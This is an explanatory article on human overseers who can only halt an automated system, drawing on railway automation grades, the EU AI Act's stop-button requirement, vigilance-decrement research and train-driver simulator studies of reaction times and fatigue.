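# Human overseers whose only power is to stop an AI system

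## What a stop-only overseer is

A stop-only overseer is a person who watches an automated system and can halt it, but cannot steer it, correct it or do its task. People in several trades come close to this role, and they are there mainly in case something goes wrong. A driver sits in the cab of a train that drives itself, and a monitor rides in a robotaxi, a taxi without a human driver. A software developer watches an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement) and can interrupt it with a keystroke.

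Adding such an overseer to a machine is fairly easy, since it takes little more than a stop button and a seat. It is harder to tell how much safety the overseer adds. That depends on whether people stay attentive while a machine works properly for hours, notice a fault when it occurs, and act soon enough. When they fail, someone also has to decide who is responsible for the harm. Railways have long experience with these problems, through drivers who supervise automatic trains, devices that check whether the driver is alert, and equipment that brakes a train when the driver does nothing.

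### Run or halt

At each moment, a stop-only overseer can either let the system run or halt it. Doing nothing lets it run, so the system behaves the same whether the overseer has checked everything and is satisfied or has fallen asleep. The overseer can't make smaller corrections. If a train is travelling at 100 km/h where 60 would be safe, the overseer can stop it but can't slow it to 60. The overseer can err by halting a system that was working properly (a false stop) or by failing to halt one that was about to cause harm (a missed stop).

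At an approval gate, by contrast, the system waits until a person permits the next action. The work therefore stops if that person is absent, whereas it continues if a stop-only overseer is absent. People at gates can approve actions without reading them, but they still have to click. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running machines, puts both arrangements on one scale of autonomy for AI agents. At the low end are tools that only propose actions for a person to approve, and at the high end are systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. Stop-only oversight belongs at the high end.

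A person who takes over from the automation does the task by hand and can use milder remedies than a halt, such as slowing down or going around an obstacle. But that person needs the skill to do the task, working controls and an understanding of the situation at that moment. To halt the system, a person only needs to judge that continuing is worse than stopping.

Advice is weaker than either, because somebody else decides whether to follow it. The difference between advising and stopping can be small. Perez describes how railway passengers may raise an alarm, which drivers and controllers then validate. A passenger is only advising if the driver may overrule the alarm, but holds a stop control if pulling a handle applies the brakes directly.

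Finally, some equipment stops a machine when the human doesn't respond. A vigilance device in a train cab brakes the train unless the driver keeps showing signs of being alert, for instance by pressing a pedal. This fixes the worst feature of stop-only oversight, which is that the machine keeps running if the overseer does nothing. But the device monitors only the driver, so it won't brake the train if an alert driver overlooks a fallen tree on the track.

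Perez argues that stopping and oversight are separate subjects. A stop is a fail-safe for when the ordinary safeguards have failed, so it is narrower than continuous supervision, and it need not involve a person, since a machine can stop itself. A stop-only overseer combines the two, supervising the system but able to intervene only by using the fail-safe.

### Automatic trains and their grades

Automatic train operation accelerates and brakes a train and stops it at stations. Automatic train protection is separate equipment that brakes the train when it exceeds a speed limit or its permission to proceed. In the common European design, the European Train Control System (ETCS) provides the protection, and automatic operation can drive only where ETCS guards the train's movement, according to *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023) from EUG, a users' group of European railways. The group's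 companion *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) classes automatic operation, the part a driver watches all day, as "not a safety critical system" and leaves the safety functions to other equipment such as ETCS.

Railways use Grades of Automation (GoA) to describe how staff and equipment share the work. The grade depends on which basic functions staff are responsible for and which the system is responsible for, according to *Automated metros*, a guide from UITP, the international public transport association. The current standard for metros and other urban lines, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), covers GoA1 to GoA4. Klemenz and Norrenbrock (2014), in *Automated Metros*, also describe GoA0, in which the driver alone must ensure a safe route, a safe distance from other trains and a safe speed. UITP compares GoA0 to a tram in street traffic.

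| Grade | Usual name | Who accelerates and brakes | Who watches for obstacles and people on the track | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | On-sight operation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Non-automated | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Semi-automated | Automatic train operation | Driver | Driver in the cab |
| GoA3 | Driverless | Automatic train operation | Equipment | Attendant |
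| GoA4 | Unattended | Automatic train operation | Equipment | Nobody competent to drive |

The definitions differ slightly. Klemenz and Norrenbrock define GoA1 as equipment ensuring a safe route and safe separation while staff do the rest, whereas in EUG's definition ETCS also enforces speed. A train can also change grade during a journey. If a member of staff starts driving a GoA3 or GoA4 train, EUG counts it as GoA2 when automatic driving is still available and as GoA1 when it is not.

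GoA2 is the relevant grade here because a person watches a machine drive. That person still has to see the track and deal with incidents, which engineers had to automate before they could remove the driver. According to Rail JU, the EU's rail research body, the specification for the higher grades adds one component that emulates the driver's perception and another that emulates the driver's behaviour in an incident.

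Responsibility follows roughly the same line. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, write that safety responsibility stays with the driver in GoA2 and shifts to the system in GoA3 and GoA4. But in automatic driving "the driver is not responsible for train movements", according to the European Railway Agency's *Automatic Driving (AD)* chapter in the official handbook for drivers. One can reconcile the two by separating driving the train from watching the track, as Klemenz and Norrenbrock do, though that separation might be harder to maintain after a collision.

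### The definition applied to four cases

The European Railway Agency handbook describes what a GoA2 driver can do while automatic driving is on. Pushing the power lever has no effect on the train's speed, and a warning sounds until the driver returns the lever to neutral. Any brake command from the driver takes precedence and switches automatic driving off. Up to this point the role is stop-only, because the driver cannot speed the train up, or slow it slightly and leave the automation in charge.

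A GoA2 driver resembles a stop-only overseer only between stations, and even there can always take over the driving. After braking, the driver can carry on by hand, and a button on the display switches off automatic driving without braking. Before each departure, the driver must check that it is safe to start and then press a button, which is an approval gate. The driver can also have the train skip a stop when the timetable or an instruction requires it, work the doors, and move a train that has halted in the wrong place. Evidence from railways therefore probably makes stop-only oversight look somewhat better than it is, because a person who can brake lightly and drive on has less reason to hesitate than one who can only order a complete stop.

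The handbook also describes faults after which the equipment stops the train if the driver does nothing. When the equipment loses one of its own operating conditions, for example because its data are inconsistent, it disengages with a warning sound. If the condition is not restored and the driver has not reacted within five seconds, it applies the full service brake. The driver's vigilance matters for faults that the equipment cannot detect, most obviously an obstacle on the line.

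An escalator has the simplest stop control of the four cases. A rider can press the red button without permission or expertise, but cannot change the escalator's speed or direction. This is a pure stop-only power, but nobody has assigned the rider to watch. Perez recounts a death that shows how much this can matter. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, and none pressed the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. The escalator was the same both times and only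 people's behaviour changed, though two incidents cannot prove that the campaign caused the change.

A monitor in the passenger seat of a robotaxi is assigned to watch the car and has a button to stop it. Such monitors have no pedals or wheel of their own, so they are closer to being purely stop-only overseers than a train driver is. They may be able to speak to passengers or call remote staff. They could perhaps lean across and grab the wheel, but this isn't a dependable way to take over.

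The user of a software agent is a stop-only overseer only part of the time. After interrupting the agent, the user can rewrite the instructions, undo some of the changes, or finish the job by hand. Some agents also pause for approval before certain actions. Between those pauses, though, a user who wants to prevent the agent's next action has to interrupt it. "Stop-only" is therefore best read as a description of what someone can do while a system is running, since hardly anyone is limited to stopping it for a whole working day.

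### The stop button in EU law

The role, or at least its stop control, appears in legislation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that carries some of the Act's heaviest duties. Under point 4(e), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". In a safe state, the halted system causes no further harm.

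The overseer must also be able to do more than stop the system. Under point (d), the same people must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and under point (a), to understand its limits and monitor it for anomalies. All of these abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for arrangements that rely mainly on the stop button. Perez objects that the requirement is rarely specified in enough detail to settle who may stop the system, when, or what counts as a safe state.

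### What a successful stop takes

A button that works is only a small part of a stop that works. Suppose that a fault has begun and will cause harm unless someone halts the system. Then five things have to happen in order:

1. The overseer is attending to the system when the fault becomes visible.
2. The overseer notices it, which means telling it apart from normal running.
3. The overseer decides to stop. The riders who pulled at the trapped man had evidently noticed him, and they still did not press the button.
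4. The overseer acts, and the halt takes effect, within the time budget: the time between the first visible sign of the fault and the harm.
5. The system reaches a safe state. An escalator usually does, although a sudden halt can throw riders off balance. A chemical plant may not, because an abrupt shutdown can release the very heat, pressure or gas that the running process was holding in check. A halted AI agent, Perez points out, can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that it has already sent.

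Write A, N, D, T and S for these events. The chance that the stop succeeds is then

$$P(A) \times P(N \mid A) \times P(D \mid A,N) \times P(T \mid A,N,D) \times P(S \mid A,N,D,T)$$

where each factor is the chance of one step given that all the earlier steps went well. The formula assumes that no step can be skipped. That is roughly right, though an alarm can sometimes bring back an overseer whose attention has wandered.

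As an example with invented numbers, suppose an overseer is attentive 80% of the time, notices 70% of the faults that appear while attentive, decides to stop the system in 80% of the cases noticed, and acts in time in 60% of the cases decided. If every timely halt leads to a safe state, the overseer safely halts the system for about 27% of faults (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6), even though none of the four rates looks disastrous by itself. If only 90% of timely halts led to a safe state, the figure would fall to about 24%.

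Improving a single step has a limited effect. Perfect attention alone would raise the 27% to about 34%. Raising the last figure from 60% to 90% instead, perhaps by making faults visible earlier, would bring it to about 40%. For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, with a safe state still guaranteed, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

The factors must be conditional probabilities, which are easy to get wrong with real data. Tiredness probably lowers attention, noticing and speed together, so success rates that researchers measured separately, on different and well-rested people, may not multiply to the right answer. The product also leaves out false stops, so an overseer who halted the train every few minutes would score very well because they would miss very few faults.

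## Why attention falls when faults are rare

To stop a system in time, an overseer has to be paying attention when a fault appears and notice it. Psychologists call this ability vigilance. Their best-known finding about it is the vigilance decrement, which means that people detect fewer rare events the longer they keep watch.

### Mackworth's clock

The research began with a military problem. According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. The operators had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter about tank crews, reports that they missed more submarines the longer they watched.

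Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white clock face. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved one step every second and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, of which there were 12 in 20 minutes. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so between 1 in 100 and 1 in 150 movements was a skip. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

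Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to the National Research Council chapter. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two. Even fresh observers therefore missed between 15% and 33% of signals, which matters at least as much for safety as the later decline.

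The decline also seems to level off. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the loss was rapid and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The loss was small for stationary signals and larger for moving ones, which Teichner attributed to eye fatigue in addition to declining attention. If this holds outside the laboratory, shortening a watch from two hours to one would achieve little, because most of the loss occurs before the first hour ends.

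Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another condition, participants watched the clock while waiting for telephone instructions, and after an hour they received a single message telling them to try harder. Waiting for the call worsened their performance overall, but their detections rose sharply when it came. A warning that an aircraft on a second display had entered a danger zone, and that more signals were likely, had no effect. Klein and Feltmate conclude that interruptions and feedback helped, but urging people to be especially attentive did not. The telephone message probably worked because it was an interruption.

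### Caution, sensitivity and lapses

An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them apart from normal events, or may simply want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses the hit rate *H*, the share of signals that the observer reports, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of normal events that the observer wrongly reports as signals. For a stop-only overseer, a hit is a correct stop and a false alarm is a false stop. Marinakos (1997), in *Effects of Control Automation on Operator Attention and Risk Probability*, a thesis on high-speed trains, gives the usual formula for sensitivity:

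$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence for a fault. Normal events scatter around one average and faults around a higher one, and *d′* is the distance between the two averages. The observer reports a fault when the evidence exceeds a threshold, the response criterion. A common measure of it is

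$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where a higher *c* means that the observer demands more evidence.

In the table below, the hit rate falls from 85% to 75%, as it did in one of the three laboratories. The false alarm rates are invented to show how the same fall can arise in different ways.

| Observer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 85% | 2.00% | 3.09 | 0.51 |
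| Later, more cautious | 75% | 0.79% | 3.09 | 0.87 |
| Later, less sensitive | 75% | 4.50% | 2.37 | 0.51 |
| Later, looking away about 12% of the time | 75% | 1.76% | 2.78 | 0.72 |

The last row is a problem for researchers. Whenever this observer looks, they are as sensitive and as cautious as before, but the formulas make them appear less sensitive and more cautious.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why attention falls, as Klein and Feltmate recount. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers came to require stronger evidence before reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that observers lost sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events. In 1979, Parasuraman tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. However,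 in 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks.

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of these apparent losses of sensitivity were artefacts. Observers in modern experiments make hardly any false alarms, and a rate near zero can't fall much further. If observers grow more cautious, only their hits fall, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals and adding the names of other animals as lures, which produced more false alarms. Responses to the targets and lures showed that people's criterion for reporting a target shifted, but their sensitivity did not fall.

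Newer methods have not settled whether sensitivity really falls. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals and found lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses, which are moments when the observer fails to respond at all. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to a large existing data set in 2022, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses and very low false alarm rates can create a false loss of sensitivity, but hold that real losses sometimes happen. Greater caution looks like the most dependable finding, and lapses are a serious alternative to lost sensitivity as the explanation for the rest of the decline.

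How to improve an overseer's performance depends on why they fail to stop the system. A clearer display helps someone who can't tell a fault from normal operation, but does little for someone who is looking elsewhere. Someone who sees the fault but hesitates may need different instructions about when to stop the system.

### When a fault is one event in ten thousand

Suppose that a fault is present in 1 of 10,000 observation periods. An overseer halts the system in 90% of the periods with a fault and in 1% of the periods without one. Then

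$$\frac{\text{false stops}}{\text{correct stops}} = \frac{0.9999 \times 0.01}{0.0001 \times 0.90} \approx 111$$

This overseer makes about 111 false stops for each correct one, so when they press the button, the chance that something is wrong is below 1%. If each period lasts ten seconds, a fault occurs about every 28 hours and a false stop about every 17 minutes, which is too often for a railway to operate.

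The overseer could respond by requiring more evidence before stopping the system. The rates in the example imply a *d′* of about 3.6. If that stays the same and the overseer cuts false stops to 0.009% of normal periods, the hit rate falls to about 45%, and there are still two false stops for each correct one. So an overseer may miss many rare faults without being lazy or inattentive. How much evidence the overseer should require depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

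Experiments suggest that people do adjust this way. Klein and Feltmate describe a study by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) in which the share of trials with a signal varied from 2% to 36%. Both hits and false alarms rose as signals became more common. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies found that observers begin by expecting too many signals and then report fewer, moving towards the true rate. Part of the vigilance decrement may therefore come from people learning how rare signals are. Assuming that the same adjustment continues down to 1 in 10,000 is an extrapolation, but there is no obvious reason it would stop.

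### Tired, bored or thinking of something else

Learning can explain growing caution, but not lapses. Overload theories hold that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can restore it. They predict that performance declines more steeply when the task is harder, as several experiments have found. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites studies in which performance fell further when people also had to hold locations in memory. In *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, weak electrical stimulation of the brain reduced the decline only when the task was demanding, which suggests that attention may fail for different reasons in hard and easy tasks.

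Watching is also more tiring than it looks. The National Research Council chapter describes a three-hour watch that raised participants' stress hormones, and studies in which people rated watching tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic. In one experiment, self-reported fatigue rose by 120% in 40 minutes.

According to underload theories, the task is too dull to hold attention, so people carry on mindlessly. The best evidence comes from complicated displays. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline in performance, although the observers still missed signals. But when Jerison used three displays, performance declined almost from the first signal. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental work helped only up to a fairly low level and then made things worse. Giving a bored overseer more to do may therefore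 help or harm, depending on the amount.

Mind-wandering is a more specific account, in which attention moves to other thoughts instead of running out. It fits the lapses well. It also fits the effect of the telephone message in Mackworth's experiment, since a short call could bring wandering attention back but would hardly restore attention that had run out. On the overload account, though, the call may have made people try harder with the attention they had left. Both accounts predict the recovery after a half-hour break, so it doesn't help decide between them.

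Klein and Feltmate think that several of these causes often act together and that no single theory will explain every case. Judging from what the job demands, boredom and mind-wandering seem more likely problems for someone watching a reliable machine on a quiet day. Overload is more plausible when the overseer has to follow fast, complicated activity.

### Complacency and Bainbridge's irony

The vigilance decrement occurs even when people watch a clock hand, which they have no reason to trust. Complacency is a separate claim that people check a machine less because they trust it after it has worked well. Complacency need not grow during a watch, and an overseer could return from a long break rested but just as complacent.

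In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of trusting the machine from the ordinary decline in attention over time. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), as summarised in the unsigned article *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, found that people monitoring an automated system were slow to detect even a single failure, and that detection worsened over time. The slowness could come from trust, while the worsening looks more like the ordinary decline in attention.

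*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation. They are then least prepared to step in when it matters most. This can happen even to operators who are alert and suspicious of the system. A break won't fix it, because they lack experience of doing the task.

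Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to overseers whose sole power is to stop the system, because they don't need to be able to do its job. They still need to know what normal operation looks like and which departures from it are dangerous, and people usually learn this by doing the job themselves. Railways can at least put former drivers in the cab, but a new overseer who has only watched may never learn it.

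### Is real work better than the laboratory?

One objection is that few jobs are as dreary as watching a clock hand. Experiments also often use people with little practice, and Teichner pointed out that practice considerably reduces missed signals. Fisk and Schneider (1981) gave people several hundred trials, until they detected the targets automatically, and their detection rate no longer declined over time. Real faults may also stay visible, whereas the clock hand's skipped step is over in a second. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals persist. In a train simulator, Marinakos found the smallest decline among drivers whose train drove itself.

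These are good reasons not to apply the laboratory percentages directly to a train cab, but they don't show that real watches go well. A tree on the track stays there, but the train keeps approaching it, so a slow response can be as bad as none. Response times also lengthen during a watch, as McCormack reported in 1958. The practice Fisk and Schneider provided took hundreds of encounters with the same kind of target, but an overseer of a reliable machine may see few faults of any kind.

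The problem also appears in more realistic settings, and Mackworth's research began with one. In a study by Johnson and McMenemy, described in the National Research Council chapter, soldiers spent three hours on simulated sentry duty, watching for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. They became slower to detect the targets, and their mood shifted from vigour to fatigue. Johnson and McMenemy suggested limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

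The rarity of real faults probably makes the problem worse. Laboratory researchers call one target a minute a low rate, as Marinakos observes, but real failures are far less frequent. If rarer signals make people more cautious about reporting them, experiments could understate how many faults an overseer misses, even if they overstate the decline within a single watch. This is very hard to check because, at one fault every 28 hours, as in the example above, a researcher would need about 2,800 hours of watching to observe 100 faults.

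### What changes when the overseer can only stop

The clock experiments did not compare people who could only stop a system with people who could also steer it, so the effect of a stop-only role can only be inferred. A person who controls a train's speed constantly makes small decisions. Each one is a reason to look at the track, and the train's response shows whether the decision was right. A stop-only overseer has no such adjustments to keep them engaged. The result from Marinakos's simulator suggests that more control does not always improve attention, but those drivers could do more than stop the train.

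The overseer also gets almost no practice and very little feedback. While the machine runs properly, they learn nothing about how well they are watching, and after a stop they may never learn whether harm would have followed. This is a serious handicap because feedback is one of the few things that reduce the decrement. Mackworth found this in his research, and *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) again found a benefit, which depended on the observer's cognitive ability.

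People who have only a stop control probably also wait for better evidence, since they can't act on a vague suspicion by slowing down a little and looking again. Broadbent and Gregory thought that in many tasks the decline in detections over time was a growing reluctance to report doubtful signals. That reluctance is likely to be stronger when the only way to report one is to stop a full train.

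## What studies of train drivers show

Train simulators allow a more direct test than watching a clock face does, because researchers can have the same person drive a train and then watch it drive itself. Watching might make the person more tired, or make them stop the train late or not at all. Fatigue and poor braking are separate findings, because a tired driver may still brake in time, while an alert one may brake late because the autopilot has worked so well that they were looking at something else.

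### Faults in the cab and cars on the crossing

An early comparison of manual and automated driving for high-speed trains came from MIT in the 1990s. Lanzilotta and Sheridan (2005), in *Human Factors Phase III*, gave 12 people from the MIT student population six hours of training and then tested each for nine hours over three sessions. In one session, the participants drove by hand. In another, they had a cruise control that held the speed they chose and a system that stopped the train at the right point in a station, which together counted as partial automation. In the third, an autopilot controlled the speed for the whole trip.

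Over the nine hours, each participant faced three problems six times each: a brake tank losing pressure, a motor cutting out, and a car stuck on a level crossing. They fixed the first two with controls in the cab and had to brake for the third. The table gives average response times in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Problem | Manual driving | Partial automation | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
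| Loss of brake pressure | 22.8 (16.3) | 32.7 (30.4) | 22.0 (16.4) |
| Motor failure | 11.4 (15.1) | 20.1 (29.5) | 12.7 (10.6) |
| Car stuck on crossing | 4.1 (4.2) | 4.1 (3.5) | 5.1 (4.4) |

The autopilot made almost no difference to how quickly people dealt with faults in the cab, but partial automation made their response times much more variable. The slowest response to a brake fault took 119 seconds with partial automation, compared with 62 seconds in manual driving and 78 with the autopilot. Lanzilotta and Sheridan suggest that people using cruise control looked at the instruments less because they were looking out of the window for places where they had to change speed. This is plausible, but they inferred it from response times and did not use eye movements. They compared the variation in response times using Bartlett's test, which tends to exaggerate differences when a few responses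 are very slow, as some were here.

For the stuck car, they found no significant difference between the three modes. This is weak evidence that the autopilot doesn't slow drivers' responses, because there were only 24 such events in each mode. A rough 95% confidence interval for the autopilot's effect runs from 1.4 seconds faster than manual driving to 3.4 seconds slower, and at 100 km/h a train covers about 95 metres in 3.4 seconds. Participants also knew where to look because, as Lanzilotta and Sheridan point out, the crossings were at fixed places on the route, whereas a tree can fall anywhere.

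The autopilot session resembles stop-only oversight fairly closely when a car blocks the crossing, because the participant only has to notice the car and brake. The other two problems resemble it less, because the participant repairs them while the journey continues. Nine of the 12 participants rated their awareness of the situation lowest with the autopilot, but six ranked it their favourite way to run the train. Most felt they had too little to do even when driving by hand.

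### Better informed, but later to stop

Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer (2005), in *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention*, made a similar comparison on an upgraded version of the simulator. They analysed data from 12 participants, again mostly MIT students. Each participant made three 45-minute round trips, one driving by hand, one with cruise control and one with an autopilot.

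Marinakos and colleagues wanted faults to be rarer than in Lanzilotta and Sheridan's earlier experiment, which they describe as having six per 45-minute trip. But the design Lanzilotta and Sheridan set out has 18 problems over nine round trips, or two per trip. Marinakos and colleagues gave their participants two equipment faults per trip and usually a stuck car as well, so the later experiment probably had more problems per trip.

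The equipment faults were a motor cutting out and a bearing overheating. Participants caught 22 of 27 faults with the autopilot, 18 with cruise control and 21 when driving by hand. These differences were not statistically significant, but the numbers are too small to show that the modes are equal. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from the autopilot being 18 percentage points worse than manual driving to 25 points better. Participants might also have caught many of the missed faults with more time. The motor fault cleared itself after 12 seconds and the bearing fault after 20, and Marinakos explains in the thesis on this experiment that these limits matched people's average response times in earlier tests.

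Sensitivity was about the same in all three modes. Participants using the autopilot were somewhat readier to report a fault and raised six false alarms, compared with two in manual driving. The difference in readiness was significant only at the 10% level. Over the three 15-minute parts of a trip, detections fell from 22 of 27 to 20 and then 19, while false alarms went from five to six to none. Marinakos and colleagues conclude that people became much more cautious towards the end. That may be true, but their measure of caution reaches its maximum whenever there are no false alarms, so it suggests a larger change than a handful of button presses can support.

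The clearest benefit of automation appeared when the experimenters paused the simulation, blanked the displays and asked participants what was going on. Participants using the autopilot gave the most accurate answers about bearing temperature, motor status and the train's position. One explained that not having to adjust the speed left time to check everything else systematically. However, participants using the autopilot also knew the least about their speed.

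When a car got stuck on the crossing, participants had to react quickly. They stopped farthest from the car when driving by hand, closer with cruise control and closest with the autopilot. One participant stopped 95 metres short in manual driving but about 4 metres short in each of the automated modes. The evidence that automation delayed participants' responses is weaker than the report's wording suggests. The comparisons with manual driving gave *t* values of 2.04 for the autopilot and 1.90 for cruise control, with 18 degrees of freedom. These pass the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. The two-sided *p*-values are about 0.06 and 0.07. The stuck cars were also at different crossings in different modes, which could account for part of the difference.

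Marinakos and colleagues think that people using the autopilot may have seen the car just as early, but then lost time checking their speed before deciding how hard to brake. Everyone first applied the full service brake, the strongest ordinary braking, and then chose whether and when to use the emergency brake. If so, this would also explain why Lanzilotta and Sheridan found no clear delay, since they timed only the first full application of either brake.

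If part of the delay came from working out how hard to brake, overseers who can only order a complete stop should respond faster. However, Marinakos and colleagues don't report separately when people noticed the car, so they may instead have been slow to notice it.

Ten of the 12 participants said the autopilot gave them the least work, but nine found it the most stressful mode and eight preferred to drive by hand. One described having to "jump from passively driving to actively driving" when a car blocked the track. An overseer who can only stop the train doesn't have to take over the driving, since somebody else has to get the train moving again.

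### When emergency braking begins

An Australian experiment measured something closer to a stop command. In *Level of automation* (2012), Spring, McIntosh and colleagues trained 40 students to drive a simple computer simulation of a passenger train. Each student was in one of four groups. The first group drove by hand, the second drove by hand with signals displayed in the cab, the third also had equipment that intervened if the train went too fast, and the fourth supervised an autopilot.

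A trackside signal failed once in the first ten minutes and again after an hour. A preliminary paper by Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2008), also called *Level of automation*, describes the failure as deliberately inconspicuous. The researchers recorded how far the train still was from the failed signal when the student began emergency braking.

Spring, McIntosh and Baysari (2009) report in *Counteracting the negative effects of high levels of train automation* that students in the autopilot group started emergency braking later than those in the three other groups, who all drove the train themselves. In-cab signals alone may have helped, since students who had them tended to respond earlier than those driving without any aid. The harm appeared when the machine took over the driving, which makes it hard to argue that all automation dulls attention.

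Performance also tended to decline over the hour only in the autopilot group, but this was just a trend. Growing tiredness therefore probably does not fully explain the late braking. People may have watched the line less closely from the start because they did not have to drive the train.

Of the simulator experiments described here, this one bears most directly on stop-only oversight. It measured a single action, emergency braking, and the delay arose before anyone had to handle the train afterwards. It is also evidence against the hopeful reading of Marinakos's result, because here people were late even to start braking. But the groups were small, with about ten students each if Spring and colleagues divided them equally, and the simulator was crude.

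### Professional drivers

Experience does not seem to remove the delay. Brandenburger and Jipp (2017), in *Effects of Expertise for Automatic Train Operations*, tested 26 train drivers in a high-fidelity simulator and found that they reacted more slowly to unexpected critical events under automatic speed control than under manual control. *Automation in Railway Operations*, by Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues, also reports that earlier research found slower reactions and poorer performance in critical events when trains drove themselves. Like real GoA2 drivers, the people in these studies could take over the driving.

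One reason may be where drivers look. In eye-tracking studies that Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe, drivers whose signals appeared on an ETCS display watched the display continuously and only glanced at the track. This is sensible for following in-cab signals but a poor way to look for a fallen tree. The shift in gaze begins with the in-cab display, even without an autopilot.

This seems to conflict with Spring's finding that in-cab signals tended to help. The most likely explanation is that the two findings concern different events. A display in the cab can help a driver recognise that a signal is wrong, but it can also draw attention away from an obstacle that no display shows.

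### Does supervising make drivers more tired?

The evidence that automation itself causes fatigue is weaker than the evidence that it delays reactions. In *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017) followed 26 drivers through a two-hour simulator study with manual and automated driving. Fatigue, measured physiologically and by asking the drivers, rose significantly over time, but they found no effect of automation on it. With only 26 drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest extra effect of supervising. Naumann and Brandenburger, in *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, nevertheless list fatigue among the unfavourable effects their institute has found in GoA2.

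Automation reduces how much drivers feel they have to do. In the workload study by Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues, 14 professional drivers drove the fast sections of a simulated route by hand and 15 supervised automatic driving there. Both groups rated their workload on a scale where 100 meant just right and 200 meant very high. Ratings were lower under automation and considerably below the drivers' own optimum. Railway signallers, whom the researchers tested separately, stayed close to their optimum when a system set the routes for them. The drivers' remaining workload under automation came mostly from taking in information.

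A more recent experiment came much closer to pure watching. Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, put 14 professional drivers through three fully automated drives in a GoA2 simulator. The drivers only had to keep operating the dead man's handle (a vigilance device) and sound the horn if they saw an object on the track. During the second drive they also did a demanding 55-minute memory task, intended to bring on mental fatigue. The table compares the third drive with the first. An effect size near 0 means little consistent change, and one near 1 means almost everyone changed in the same direction.

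| Measure | Effect size | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Self-reported sleepiness | 0.83 | 0.168 |
| Missed dead man's handle reminders | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Blink duration | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Skin conductance peaks | 0.52 | 0.959 |
| Frontal theta activity in the brain | 0.51 | 0.952 |
| Reaction time to objects | 0.41 | 0.588 |
| Breathing rate | 0.27 | 0.232 |

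Only heart rate variability changed significantly, and that result is hard to interpret. Bosch and colleagues expected variability to rise with fatigue and write that every measure changed in the expected direction, but they also write that variability fell. Drivers reacted more slowly to objects and missed more reminders, which are the two results that matter most for safety, but neither change was significant. With 14 drivers and a correction for testing several measures, only a very large effect could have been significant.

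The experiment could show whether sensors can detect fatigue in a supervising driver, but even a clear result would not have shown that supervising is tiring. Every drive was automated, so there was no manual driving to compare with supervising, and the memory task was meant to tire people out. The researchers have since repeated the experiment with six drivers outside the simulator.

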